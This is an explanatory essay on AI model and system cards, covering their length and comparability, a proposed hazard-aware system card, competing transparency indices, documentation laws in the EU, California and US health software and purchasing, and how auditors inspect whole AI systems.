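Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards from leading developers for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, roughly 160 times the average Liang and colleagues found for cards on Hugging Face. A system card of that length would take about two hours to read at 240 words a minute.

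Anthropic's system cards were the longest on average. According to reviews of the two cards, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from June 2026, is 319 pages long, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, from September, is more than 200. Google's Argon report has at least 92 pages. Page counts are a poor guide to how much each company discloses, though, because Google publishes a separate model card and the layouts differ.

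The reports are also hard to compare, which may make their length more of a problem. Campsie and colleagues found that some focus on capability scores and others on safety or behaviour. Even when two companies report the same test, they may have used different versions of it or given the models different tools. In response, Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful findings about each model onto a card the size of a Pokémon card, which is much closer to the original idea of a model card.

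Developers sometimes correct these reports after publication. Anthropic fixed several errors in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 two days after release, according to the card's changelog. Some figures were labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable", and the card gave the wrong setting for the model's best result on a simulated business task. The changelog lets readers who have already quoted the card see exactly what changed.

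Since most of this reporting began as voluntary, companies have also decided which models need a report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Documentation for xAI's Grok models was also limited for a long time. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with an extensive card. xAI had published a card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025, but Campsie and colleagues presumably don't consider it extensive.

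### Red Hat's objection

*Blueprints of Trust* argues that most system cards "narrowly focus on the backend model" and leave out the components around it. The missing information includes who can access which data, what the system logs and for how long, how it isolates one customer's data from another's, which software updates it has received, and how many requests a user can make.

A company's document assistant shows why these details matter. When an employee asks a question, the software searches the company's files and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. If the search ignores file permissions, an intern who asks about pay might learn the chief executive's salary. Even a perfect description of the model wouldn't have warned the company, because the model worked correctly. The Red Hat paper argues that the risk in such an assistant often depends more on database permissions,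 connections to other data and stored text than on the model.

This information also helps after something goes wrong. For example, if a customer sees part of another customer's conversation, an engineer who knows that the system stores recent answers to save computing time can check that store first, instead of spending a week testing the model.

The objection is too strong for some of the latest reports. The Argon report covers safeguards, monitoring and account enforcement, although in only five of the first 92 pages. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* explains that the company monitors the model for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools. According to the model's system card, Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers can use that information to decide whether to add their own checks.

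A model's developer also doesn't know enough to write a card for every system that uses its model. OpenAI can describe the components of ChatGPT, but it doesn't know how a bank has set up permissions in an assistant that uses an OpenAI model. Only the bank, or the firm that built its assistant, could write a card for that system.

### The hazard-aware system card

The Red Hat paper proposes a "hazard-aware system card", which the supplier would update throughout a system's life. It has three essential parts:

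- **System blueprint:** the system's components, how data moves between them, which models and data it uses, and what it is for.
- **Hazard analysis:** a log of possible harms, the probability of each one for a given input, and the safeguards against it.
- **Incident response:** the security flaws and safety hazards that the supplier has fixed in the current version.

Each hazard would have an identifier, similar to the CVE numbers that security researchers use for software flaws. In the paper's example, users of a public health chatbot discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends, and the safety team records the problem as ASH-2025-0142. Engineers make a separate safety-checking model more sensitive to celebrity names and tell the chatbot to refer such questions to a medical professional. They then publish version 1.3 of the card, which lists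 the hazard and the fix.

The engineers in this example didn't retrain the chatbot's main model, so that model's card could have stayed the same while the chatbot became safer. A hospital considering the chatbot would learn about the problem and the fix only from a card for the whole system.

Suppliers would generate much of the card automatically when they build the system, in a format other software can read. A customer could then set a rule that blocks any system whose card lists a hazard but doesn't mention a safeguard. Automation would reduce the work and help keep the card up to date, but it can't reveal a hazard that nobody has tested for or reported.

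One weakness of the proposal is that it lets suppliers omit the hosting platform, the software that runs the model, and open-source components such as databases, so that they don't have to disclose sensitive details. Yet the paper criticises other cards for omitting some of these components. A supplier could give a high-level diagram of its document assistant without mentioning the database that leaks salaries.

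The other problem is that no central body assigns the hazard numbers. The paper suggests that companies assign their own for now, but says this could cause overlapping numbers and confusion. Two companies might give different numbers to the same jailbreak, so a customer of one wouldn't realise that the other had already fixed it. The paper includes sample code and the invented chatbot, but doesn't report a trial in which a company used the card to catch a problem.

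### The case for the present practice

Release reports concentrate on the model for a good reason. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, every product built on it could have the same ability. The developer can test for this before release, with the safeguards switched off, and thousands of customers can use the results, though few could run such a test themselves. Red Hat's card would complement this work, since a supplier could link to the developer's report and describe only the parts it had added.

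Secrecy is harder to settle because published details may help people get around the safeguards, which was also the worry about OpenAI's child-safety card. *Blueprints of Trust* counters with the example of open-source software, where publishing code helped outsiders find flaws and developers fix them faster. It recommends publishing the design, testing methods and general hazards, but sharing the exact prompts and filter settings only with trusted people. This is a sensible compromise, although the comparison with software is imperfect because a programmer can often fix a flaw completely, while a new safeguard may stop one version of a jailbreak and miss the next.

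Companies also worry about helping competitors. The Red Hat paper argues that the basic design of these models is already widely known and that companies treat too much of their data as secret. Red Hat has an interest in this argument because it sells open-source software for running AI systems, but some independent evidence suggests that openness can be compatible with running a business. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. One company that declined to take part had claimed that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies of that type. However, none of the three is among the best-known developers of frontier models, who may have more to lose.

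### Why xAI scored 14 and about 80

The Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their flagship foundation models, which are general models that others can adapt or build on. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 on the resources that went into the model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it and what happens afterwards. In 2025 the average was 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM received 95, the highest score in the Index's three years, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each received 14.

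Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged from 2024 and made several others stricter, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies became less open by 17 points. For example, a company could previously get a point for broadly describing what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to improve.

The set of companies assessed also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14 for the four companies assessed for the first time. The other nine therefore averaged about 49, so these four lowered the overall average by about eight points. Only 30% of the companies contacted submitted a report on their own practices, compared with 74% in 2024, when companies used these reports to disclose a lot of new information.

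Some companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer published its computing power, energy use or carbon emissions.

The *AI Transparency Atlas*, which also examined Hugging Face cards, has a separate scoring scheme for 50 models. It puts xAI among the leaders at about 80%, along with Microsoft and Anthropic. The two schemes give very different weight to the same topics:

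| Topic | Transparency Index | Transparency Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20% | 15% |
| Computing, hardware and energy | 9% | 5% |
| Risks, safety tests and safeguards | 15% | 49% |
| Usage and impact after release | 12% | 0% |
| Everything else | 44% | 31% |

A developer would score 78% on the Atlas if it published detailed information on everything except training data and its processing (13%), hardware, software and energy (5%), and architecture (4%). It could score at most 54 on the Index if it disclosed nothing about the resources behind its model or about usage and impact.

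Different weights can't explain the whole gap. xAI received no more than three of the 34 points for resources, so it must also have missed at least 52 of the other 66. The schemes also considered different models, which may explain part of the gap. The Index assessed Grok 3, xAI's flagship in May 2025. The Atlas came after xAI published its Grok 4.1 card, and describes that card as concentrating on refusals, resistance to attacks, dangerous uses, and openness about data and training. A company that started publishing safety tests between the two assessments would do much better on a scheme that gives those tests almost half of the marks.

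The Index and the Atlas also differ in their standards and methods. On the Index, a developer gets the point for reproducible safety tests only by publishing the code and prompts, while a detailed description may be enough for the Atlas. Two researchers independently scored each company on every Index indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and discussed their disagreements. Companies could then respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. For the Atlas, software searches the web for information on each topic. Three language models then label the topic "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label is used.

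Scoring all 50 models with the Atlas's method cost less than $3. But the paper doesn't report a comparison with human scores, and its list has 23 items in the text and 36 in the table. Wan and colleagues also tried an AI agent, but they used it to find information, not to score it. For each company, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed material that they had found on an average of eight. It also returned irrelevant results that looked relevant, so experts had to check its output. xAI may have received some credit under the Atlas's method that a person would not have given.

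Both figures can therefore be correct, because each measures how much of its own list of items a developer disclosed, judged by its own standard. Neither measures whether the information is true or the model is safe. A developer that reports in detail that its model fails half of its jailbreak tests should get the same credit as one that reports in equal detail that its model passes them all.

A developer can earn an Index point without giving the reader the information. If it doesn't know how much energy its cloud provider used, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the provider. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google received a point for explaining how it notifies users that their data may go into training, although it didn't disclose which products that data came from.

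For someone choosing a model, the scores for individual topics are more useful than the total. On the Atlas, the 50 models lost 74% of the available marks for tests of deceptive behaviour, 62% for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 58% for child safety. Child-safety tests make up only 4% of the total, so a school could find that a model with a high total has no published child-safety tests.

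## Laws that require model documentation

A few laws now require something like a model card for certain models, but most developers who publish a poor card, or none, break no law. The European Union's law covers general-purpose models, and California's covers only the very largest models. A US federal requirement has covered predictive tools in hospital software since January 2025 but will end on 28 December 2026. US agencies must also request cards when they buy language models.

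| | EU AI Act, Article 53 | California, SB 53 | US health software rule | US federal purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the document** | Providers of general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Vendors of certified health-record software who supply predictive tools | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies |
| **Who can read it** | Regulators, on request, and companies that build on the model | Anyone | Users of the software | The agency buying the model |
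| **Who can enforce the duty** | The European Commission | The state's attorney general | The certification programme | The agency buying the model |
| **Penalty** | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Loss of certification | Loss of the sale |

### The EU's Model Documentation Form

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model (the company that puts it on the European market) to document it. Annex XI lists the information for regulators, and Annex XII lists the information for companies that build the model into their own products. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form that combines the two lists, written by a working group that Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani led. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code,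 but they must comply with Article 53 either way.

Ticks beside each item on the Form show who may see it. The AI Office in the table is the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type and source of the data, such as text from web crawling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
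| How the provider cleaned and filtered the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Figure | Range | Range |
| Computing power used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Subjects, regions and languages in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steps to deal with bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models used to generate training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

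Companies that build on the model should receive their part of the Form without asking, while the AI Office receives its part only on request, either for its own work or on behalf of a national authority. The public has no right to see any of the Form. Signatories must publish contact details for requests, and the Code encourages them to consider publishing more. Article 53 separately requires a public summary of the training data.

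This division leaves gaps for the companies that use these models. Suppose a hospital with many Portuguese-speaking patients asks the supplier of its chatbot how much Portuguese the underlying model learned from. The supplier won't find the answer in its part of the Form, because only regulators see the description of the languages. The supplier can ask the model's provider for more information if it needs this to understand the model's abilities and limits. The provider normally has 14 days to reply, but can still protect its trade secrets.

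The rules offer a similar partial solution to the "hidden heritage problem" that Chae and colleagues described. Providers have to tell regulators which models they used to generate training data, but a company building a medical product would see only that the provider had ticked the box for synthetic data.

A bigger difference from the 2018 format is that the Form has no field for test results, so a provider could complete it without reporting error rates, either overall or for each group. The Act does require evaluation results for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Signatories document those results under a different chapter of the Code.

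The entry for intended use is also weaker than the original. A provider can describe either the intended uses or the restricted ones, rather than both, so it could list a few restricted uses without explaining what its model is for. The recommended length is 200 words.

### Open models and enforcement in Europe

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to produce this documentation if they publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still publish the summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

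The exemption makes sense for facts that anyone can find in the published files, such as the number of parameters. But those files don't show how the developer filtered the data or tried to reduce bias, so the law will do little to fill the empty sections in many open models' cards on Hugging Face.

People who alter a general-purpose model can count as its provider under the law, but they need to document only their changes. However, the Form requires them to name the original model and its version. This would help identify the original when an altered copy's card doesn't do so clearly, at least where the exemption doesn't apply.

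The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself if the documents aren't enough, and impose fines, including for incorrect or misleading information given in response to a request. A false entry on the Form is therefore much riskier for a provider than one on a model hub.

Providers don't submit the Form for approval. The AI Office must give a legal basis and purpose for each request, and may ask only for items it strictly needs. A false entry could therefore stay in a company's files for years before any regulator read it. Signatories must keep old versions until ten years after the model's release, so after an accident an investigator could at least see what the company had written beforehand.

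### California's transparency reports

California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate for a language model is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. Later training also counts, so if the developer used another 2 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune the model, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply.

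California's law defines "frontier model", so developers there can no longer decide for themselves what counts as one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. But outsiders will often struggle to check whether a model is above the law's computing power threshold, because many developers don't disclose how much computing power they used. The law directs a state agency to recommend updates to the definition every year, and to consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model meets it.

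California requires the developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report by the day it releases the model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. This information would fit on half a page. It covers parts of two of the nine fields in the 2018 model card format and leaves out performance, training data and known limitations. A separate California law requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post information about their training data.

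Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise in their reports their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of any outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their published safety framework. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. These developers must also follow their framework, publish any significant change to it within 30 days, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

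A developer can put all this in a model card or system card. The long release reports from companies such as Anthropic and Google probably contained most of it already, so the law mainly stops large developers from skipping such a report or leaving out the assessment of catastrophic risk. One reason the Legislature gave for the law was that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It didn't prescribe a layout, so two compliant reports may still be hard to compare.

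The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company's tests showed that its model often helped people make nerve agents, but the company wrote in its system card that the model almost always refused, the attorney general could sue. The ban doesn't cover statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. It is aimed at misrepresentation, as distinguished earlier from error and neglect.

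SB 53 is also limited to extreme harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A developer that exaggerated its model's accuracy on medical questions, or hid a racial gap in its error rates, would not normally violate the law.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may worry a company more than the fine. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish a report, but the penalty doesn't apply to them.

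No state official has to check a report before the company publishes it, so an employee who has seen the real test results may be the person most likely to catch a false statement. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and large developers must provide an anonymous way to raise concerns. Companies can redact their reports to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

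### Source attributes in US hospital software

The United States required much fuller cards for some medical tools. ONC, an office in the federal health department, runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health records. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so vendors have a strong reason to seek certification. According to a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026), nearly all non-federal general hospitals and about three-quarters of office-based physicians use certified software.

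ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* took effect in March 2024. From January 2025, vendors of certified software had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, such as a score for a patient's risk of returning to hospital. Nonalgorithmic's blog post about the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), summarises the attributes. Much like a 2018 model card, they include the tool's purpose, intended patients, risks, training data, validation and performance. Vendors also had to disclose who paid for the tool and how they would maintain and monitor it. Separately, they had to manage its risks.

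Before the rule, DIHI, an institute at Duke University, had created a voluntary "Model Facts" label for one of its own tools. ONC cited that label several times in the rule, according to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. DIHI then updated the label to fit the new requirements.

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the source attributes and the risk management requirement. It published the final rule, known as HTI-5, in October 2026. The proposal would have cut 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule cut only 14. The final rule still removed the model card requirement, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the comments on the cards had opposed the removal.

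ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule, gives its general aim as reducing the burden on developers and supporting innovation. Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons for the rule's approach to the cards: clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination.

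The official savings estimate covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the cards cost. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the savings at $108.1 million a year. The headline figure of $1.55 billion is roughly what those savings are worth today if they continue forever and are discounted by 7% a year ($108.1 million / 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion).

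### Whether anyone used the hospital cards

In the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2025), ONC wrote that it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at, recorded or changed a source attribute. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would help hospitals choose tools.

The lack of public evidence that people used the cards is only weak evidence that they didn't. Hospital staff read the cards inside the hospital's own software, so any record of use would usually be in the vendor's or hospital's logs. A committee that rejected a tool after reading its card would have had little reason to announce the decision.

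Elsewhere in the same proposal, ONC cited vendors' test results to show that doctors routinely used another feature, which combines records from different sources. Customers of Epic, a large vendor, had used it to reconcile 66 million medications. Those results were for 2024, the year before vendors had to provide the cards. ONC could have waited for similar figures on the cards or asked the vendors for them, but it relied on vendors' reports that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. The vendors may well be right, but they had also asked ONC to loosen its requirements.

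Busy doctors were also never the most likely readers of the cards. Nonalgorithmic reports that some people who commented on the proposal argued that the cards were for the teams that buy software and oversee its safety. A hospital might need to read a card only once, before it starts using a tool that scores thousands of patients. Counting how often clinicians open cards during treatment would therefore miss most of the benefit.

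However, the opponents' evidence shows only that hospitals wanted information. The California Department of Justice began asking hospitals about their algorithms in August 2022. Many replied that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were unbiased, and that they generally knew little about how vendors built their models. That inquiry started more than two years before the cards became compulsory, so its early findings don't show whether the cards solved the problem.

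The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 responses from its members rated transparency as important. This is weak evidence of demand for model cards, because people who join such a group are likely to value transparency already and may do so without reading the cards. The Coalition's own model cards were in use at 36 health systems, which is better evidence. But the letter doesn't mention any tool that a hospital rejected or changed because of a model card.

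ONC's doubts about the benefits were better supported. In 2024 it had predicted that the cards would lead hospitals to choose more accurate tools, saving up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis detection alone. By the end of 2025 it had found no research showing that hospitals were choosing better tools. It's reasonable to expect results from a costly requirement, but researchers had had less than a year, which is a short time to study hospitals' decisions and publish their findings.

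The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the cards were worth keeping, since clinicians may have ignored them while purchasing teams found them useful. The California Department of Justice suggested revising any cards that hospitals found hard to use. ONC could also have dropped the requirement to display cards to clinicians and kept a requirement to give them to purchasing teams, which would have addressed its main complaint about how people used them.

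ONC also argued, correctly, that the rule treated similar products differently. A hospital that bought a predictive tool from its health-record vendor got a card, while one that bought a similar tool from another company might not. Abolishing the cards removes this unfairness, but it leaves both hospitals without the information.

The FDA can fill only part of the gap because, as Nonalgorithmic points out, many tools built into health records don't go through its review of medical devices. Even for tools that do, the evidence may be limited. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that fewer than 2% of cleared AI devices had support from randomised trials.

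After 28 December, the rule against discrimination will still require hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, but vendors will no longer have to give them a card with the relevant information. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

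### Cards in federal purchasing

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum on "unbiased AI" that tells federal agencies to request model cards for the language models they buy. That same month, ONC proposed abolishing the hospital cards. Under that proposal, vendors would no longer have to give hospitals the kind of information that the federal government requests as a buyer.

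The memorandum asks for model, system "and/or" data cards, so an agency could accept a model card alone. It could do so even for a document assistant whose file permissions may matter more than its model.

The memorandum is meant to help agencies buy models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, but agencies would learn almost nothing about neutrality from an ordinary card with scores on science questions and programming tests. They would need to ask for specific tests, such as one that checks whether a model gives equally detailed answers to matching questions about opposing political parties.

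### What a legal duty can and can't fix

A law can make a developer produce a document it would otherwise have skipped, and can standardise the contents. A hospital comparing two certified products could look for the same 31 attributes in each, which is easier than comparing two cards whose authors each chose what to include.

Legal penalties also give developers a reason to be honest, including penalties under laws unrelated to model cards. The California Department of Justice notes that Texas settled in 2024 with a healthcare AI company accused of making false claims to healthcare providers about its products. A false figure on a voluntary card might lead to a similar case. A compulsory card makes such cases easier to bring if it must state a specific claim, such as an error rate, instead of a vague warning.

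Under these laws, the developer still chooses and runs most of the tests, and could publish only its highest score, even if that score was due to luck. The EU's Form has no field for that score, and SB 53 would apply only if the score concerned catastrophic risk. The hospital rule required information about validation and performance, but a vendor could still have picked a favourable test.

Most of these documents also describe the model but little of the system around it. The hospital rule went furthest beyond the model by requiring vendors to explain how they would monitor a tool after release. The EU has separate rules for high-risk systems, including conformity assessments.

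A Medicare pilot called WISeR shows how much results can depend on parts of a system other than the model. In six states, AI vendors help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI didn't. A model card could have reported the 62% figure correctly, but a patient's chance of approval also depended on the reviewers.

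The agency that runs Medicare found other problems by checking the service in use. In the first three months, it sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over late decisions, denials that appeared to be wrong, and an online portal that wasn't ready at launch. The public learned of the demands only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

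## How auditors inspect a whole AI system

Suppose that a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. Two safety filters read each message, and either one can block it. Each filter misses 10% of harmful messages, such as requests for help in misusing a medicine, and each has a model card that correctly reports this figure. The pharmacy wants to know how many harmful messages get past both filters, which depends on how often they fail on the same messages:

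Joint miss rate = first filter's miss rate × share of those misses that the second filter also misses

| How the failures overlap | Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| The failures are independent | 10% | 1% |
| Half of them overlap | 50% | 5% |
| Both filters fail on the same messages | 100% | 10% |

In the last case the second filter adds no protection, although it may block harmless messages that the first would have let through. The cards would be the same in all three cases. If they included results by language, the pharmacy might notice that both filters do badly on Portuguese, but it still couldn't work out the joint miss rate. An auditor can measure that rate by sending the same 1,000 harmful messages to both filters and counting how many get past both. The count should be about 10, 50 or 100, depending on the case.

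Safety engineers call safety an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts of a system interact. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) uses the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The paper points to two failures of integration: nobody had adequately reviewed how updated control software fitted into the aircraft, and pilots lacked training in countering its errors.

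AI researchers mostly measure parts of a system rather than the whole. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 papers. Of these measures, 57.3% examined the model, and Davis and colleagues put the share that examined the full system at 3%. Some measures covered more than one part, so the categories overlap. Most of the full-system measures concerned sustainability, such as total energy use, so very few concerned harm to users. Rismani and colleagues stopped collecting papers in February 2024, so these shares may have changed.

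### From testing a model to auditing a system

Auditors have no single agreed procedure for inspecting an AI system. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) tried to establish what an audit of robustness should cover. Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. The researchers selected 74 studies from 2,890 records, derived 43 requirements from them, and asked 128 people with relevant experience to rate each requirement on a five-point scale.

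About 81% of the 5,504 ratings were favourable, and 41 of the 43 requirements had the support of at least three-quarters of respondents. Two people pointed out that the list didn't cover parts from outside suppliers, so the researchers added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated.

These ratings are fairly weak evidence. About four in five respondents had three years' experience or less in assessing robustness, and only 42 of the 128 had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. Respondents could also easily agree that an audit "should" check the quality of the data because they wouldn't have to pay for it. The researchers haven't tested whether audits that follow the list find more faults. The list is still useful for reminding auditors of checks they might otherwise forget.

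Owotogbe and colleagues argue that a good result for a model can't show that the whole system is robust, because failures can start in the data, other software, output checks or the way people use the system, and then spread. One respondent wrote that failures are "rarely isolated to the model". An auditor therefore has to state which system and conditions a model's results apply to.

For example, the pharmacy's chatbot looks up the leaflet for a medicine and passes it to a language model, which writes the answer. Suppose the model answers 95% of questions correctly when it has the right leaflet, but the search software finds the right leaflet only 80% of the time. The chatbot will find the right leaflet and answer correctly for 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of questions. The 95% on the model's card would be accurate, but customers would get much worse service than it suggests.

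An inspection of the chatbot could follow the steps in this table, which draws mainly on the 44 requirements.

| Step | Evidence and access the auditor needs | What a model card can supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw the system boundary | Design documents and interviews with staff | Intended and out-of-scope uses |
| 2. List the parts | Software inventories, settings and supplier contracts | The model's version, licence and training data |
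| 3. State the requirements | Laws, company policies, past incidents, and the views of staff and customers | Known limitations and factors that affect performance |
| 4. Test the parts | Permission to send inputs to each part, and suitable test data | Error rates, thresholds and details of earlier tests |
| 5. Test the connections | A working copy of the system, and logs of what passes between the parts | The inputs and outputs the model is designed for |
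| 6. Test the system in use | Visits to the site, staff time, live records and fallback procedures | Very little beyond warnings about misuse |
| 7. Record the findings | Results, versions and settings from every test | The developer's results, for comparison |
| 8. Repeat after changes | Notice of changes by the pharmacy and its suppliers | A new version number and new results, if the developer updates the card |

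Owotogbe and colleagues describe three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access can add code, documents, data and the company's own test results. Black-box access to the chatbot would be enough to count the harmful messages that get through, but the auditor would probably need logs to find out why they do. The pharmacy may be able to provide only black-box access to a language model it rents from another company, in which case the auditor should explain how this limits the conclusion.

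### Drawing the boundary and listing the parts

The auditor first decides what counts as part of the system. The chatbot relies on its language model, filters, search software, leaflets and website, and on the pharmacists who take over difficult conversations. An auditor who left out the pharmacists could miss a serious problem. The software that runs the tills can probably be left out.

The auditor has to make any exclusions clear. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics in which the auditors examined one product and left out other tools because they couldn't access them. An employer who didn't know this might assume the whole platform had passed.

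An AI bill of materials can help with the next step. Software companies already use bills of materials to list the components in a program, so that when someone finds a flaw in a component, its users can quickly identify the programs that contain it. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of seven countries, published a voluntary set of minimum fields for AI systems. These add to the general software fields in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners.

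The AI fields fall into seven groups:

| Group | Typical fields | Possible entry for the pharmacy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Who made the list, when and with which tool | Pharmacy IT team, 3 November 2026 |
| System-level properties | Components, data flow, intended application area | Customer messages go to both filters, then to the leaflet search and the language model |
| Models | Version, producer, limitations, licence, digital fingerprint | Filter B, version 2.1, fine-tuned from the same model as filter A |
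| Datasets | Source, content, sensitivity, licence | Leaflets for 4,000 medicines |
| Infrastructure | Software libraries and hardware | Search library and cloud server |
| Security properties | Security controls, known vulnerabilities | Only pharmacists can open saved conversations |
| Key performance indicators | Uptime, response time, resistance to manipulation | Available 99.5% of the time |

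The entry for filter B would help an auditor decide what to test first. Both filters came from the same original model and may well fail on the same messages, so the joint test should be a priority. The data-flow entry shows which connections to test.

A bill of materials overlaps with a model card but is mainly for software to search, while a card is mainly for people to read. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group suggests linking to model cards from two of the bill's fields about the model, for information on training and for general reference. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used standard formats for bills of materials, began with ordinary software and have started to include information about AI.

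A bill of materials can look more complete than it is. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* also scored the bills of materials for its Hugging Face models out of 100:

| Category | Maximum points | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields, such as a serial number | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic information about the model | 20 | 82% |
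| Model card information | 30 | 20% |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68% |

These averages add up to about 57 points, and penalties for missing fields reduced the average score to 54.3. No model scored below 46.6, because the software could always fill in items such as the format and the model's name. A bill of materials could therefore get nearly half of the points with almost no information on limitations or risks. Only 211 of the 97,940 had a real model description instead of placeholder text, although the software may have missed some, as it probably did with intended uses.

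Each of those bills of materials also covered a single model, so the pharmacy would have to add the other parts itself. It would also have to add the people, because the G7 fields focus on technical components. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that a bill of materials isn't enough to secure a system unless the organisation connects it to other tools, such as software that scans for known vulnerabilities.

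### Turning requirements into tests

A requirement should specify what the auditor will test, how it should behave and under which conditions, and what result counts as a pass. For example, "The chatbot must be safe" is too vague to test, and a much better requirement is "Fewer than 1% of harmful messages in English, Polish or Portuguese get past both filters", provided that the auditor also defines "harmful".

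The pharmacy and the auditor should agree on the pass mark before the test, or they may be tempted to choose one that the chatbot already meets. The law may not provide one. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Researchers often don't provide one either. Rismani and colleagues found that only 26.9% of the measures they collected had explicit criteria for interpreting the result.

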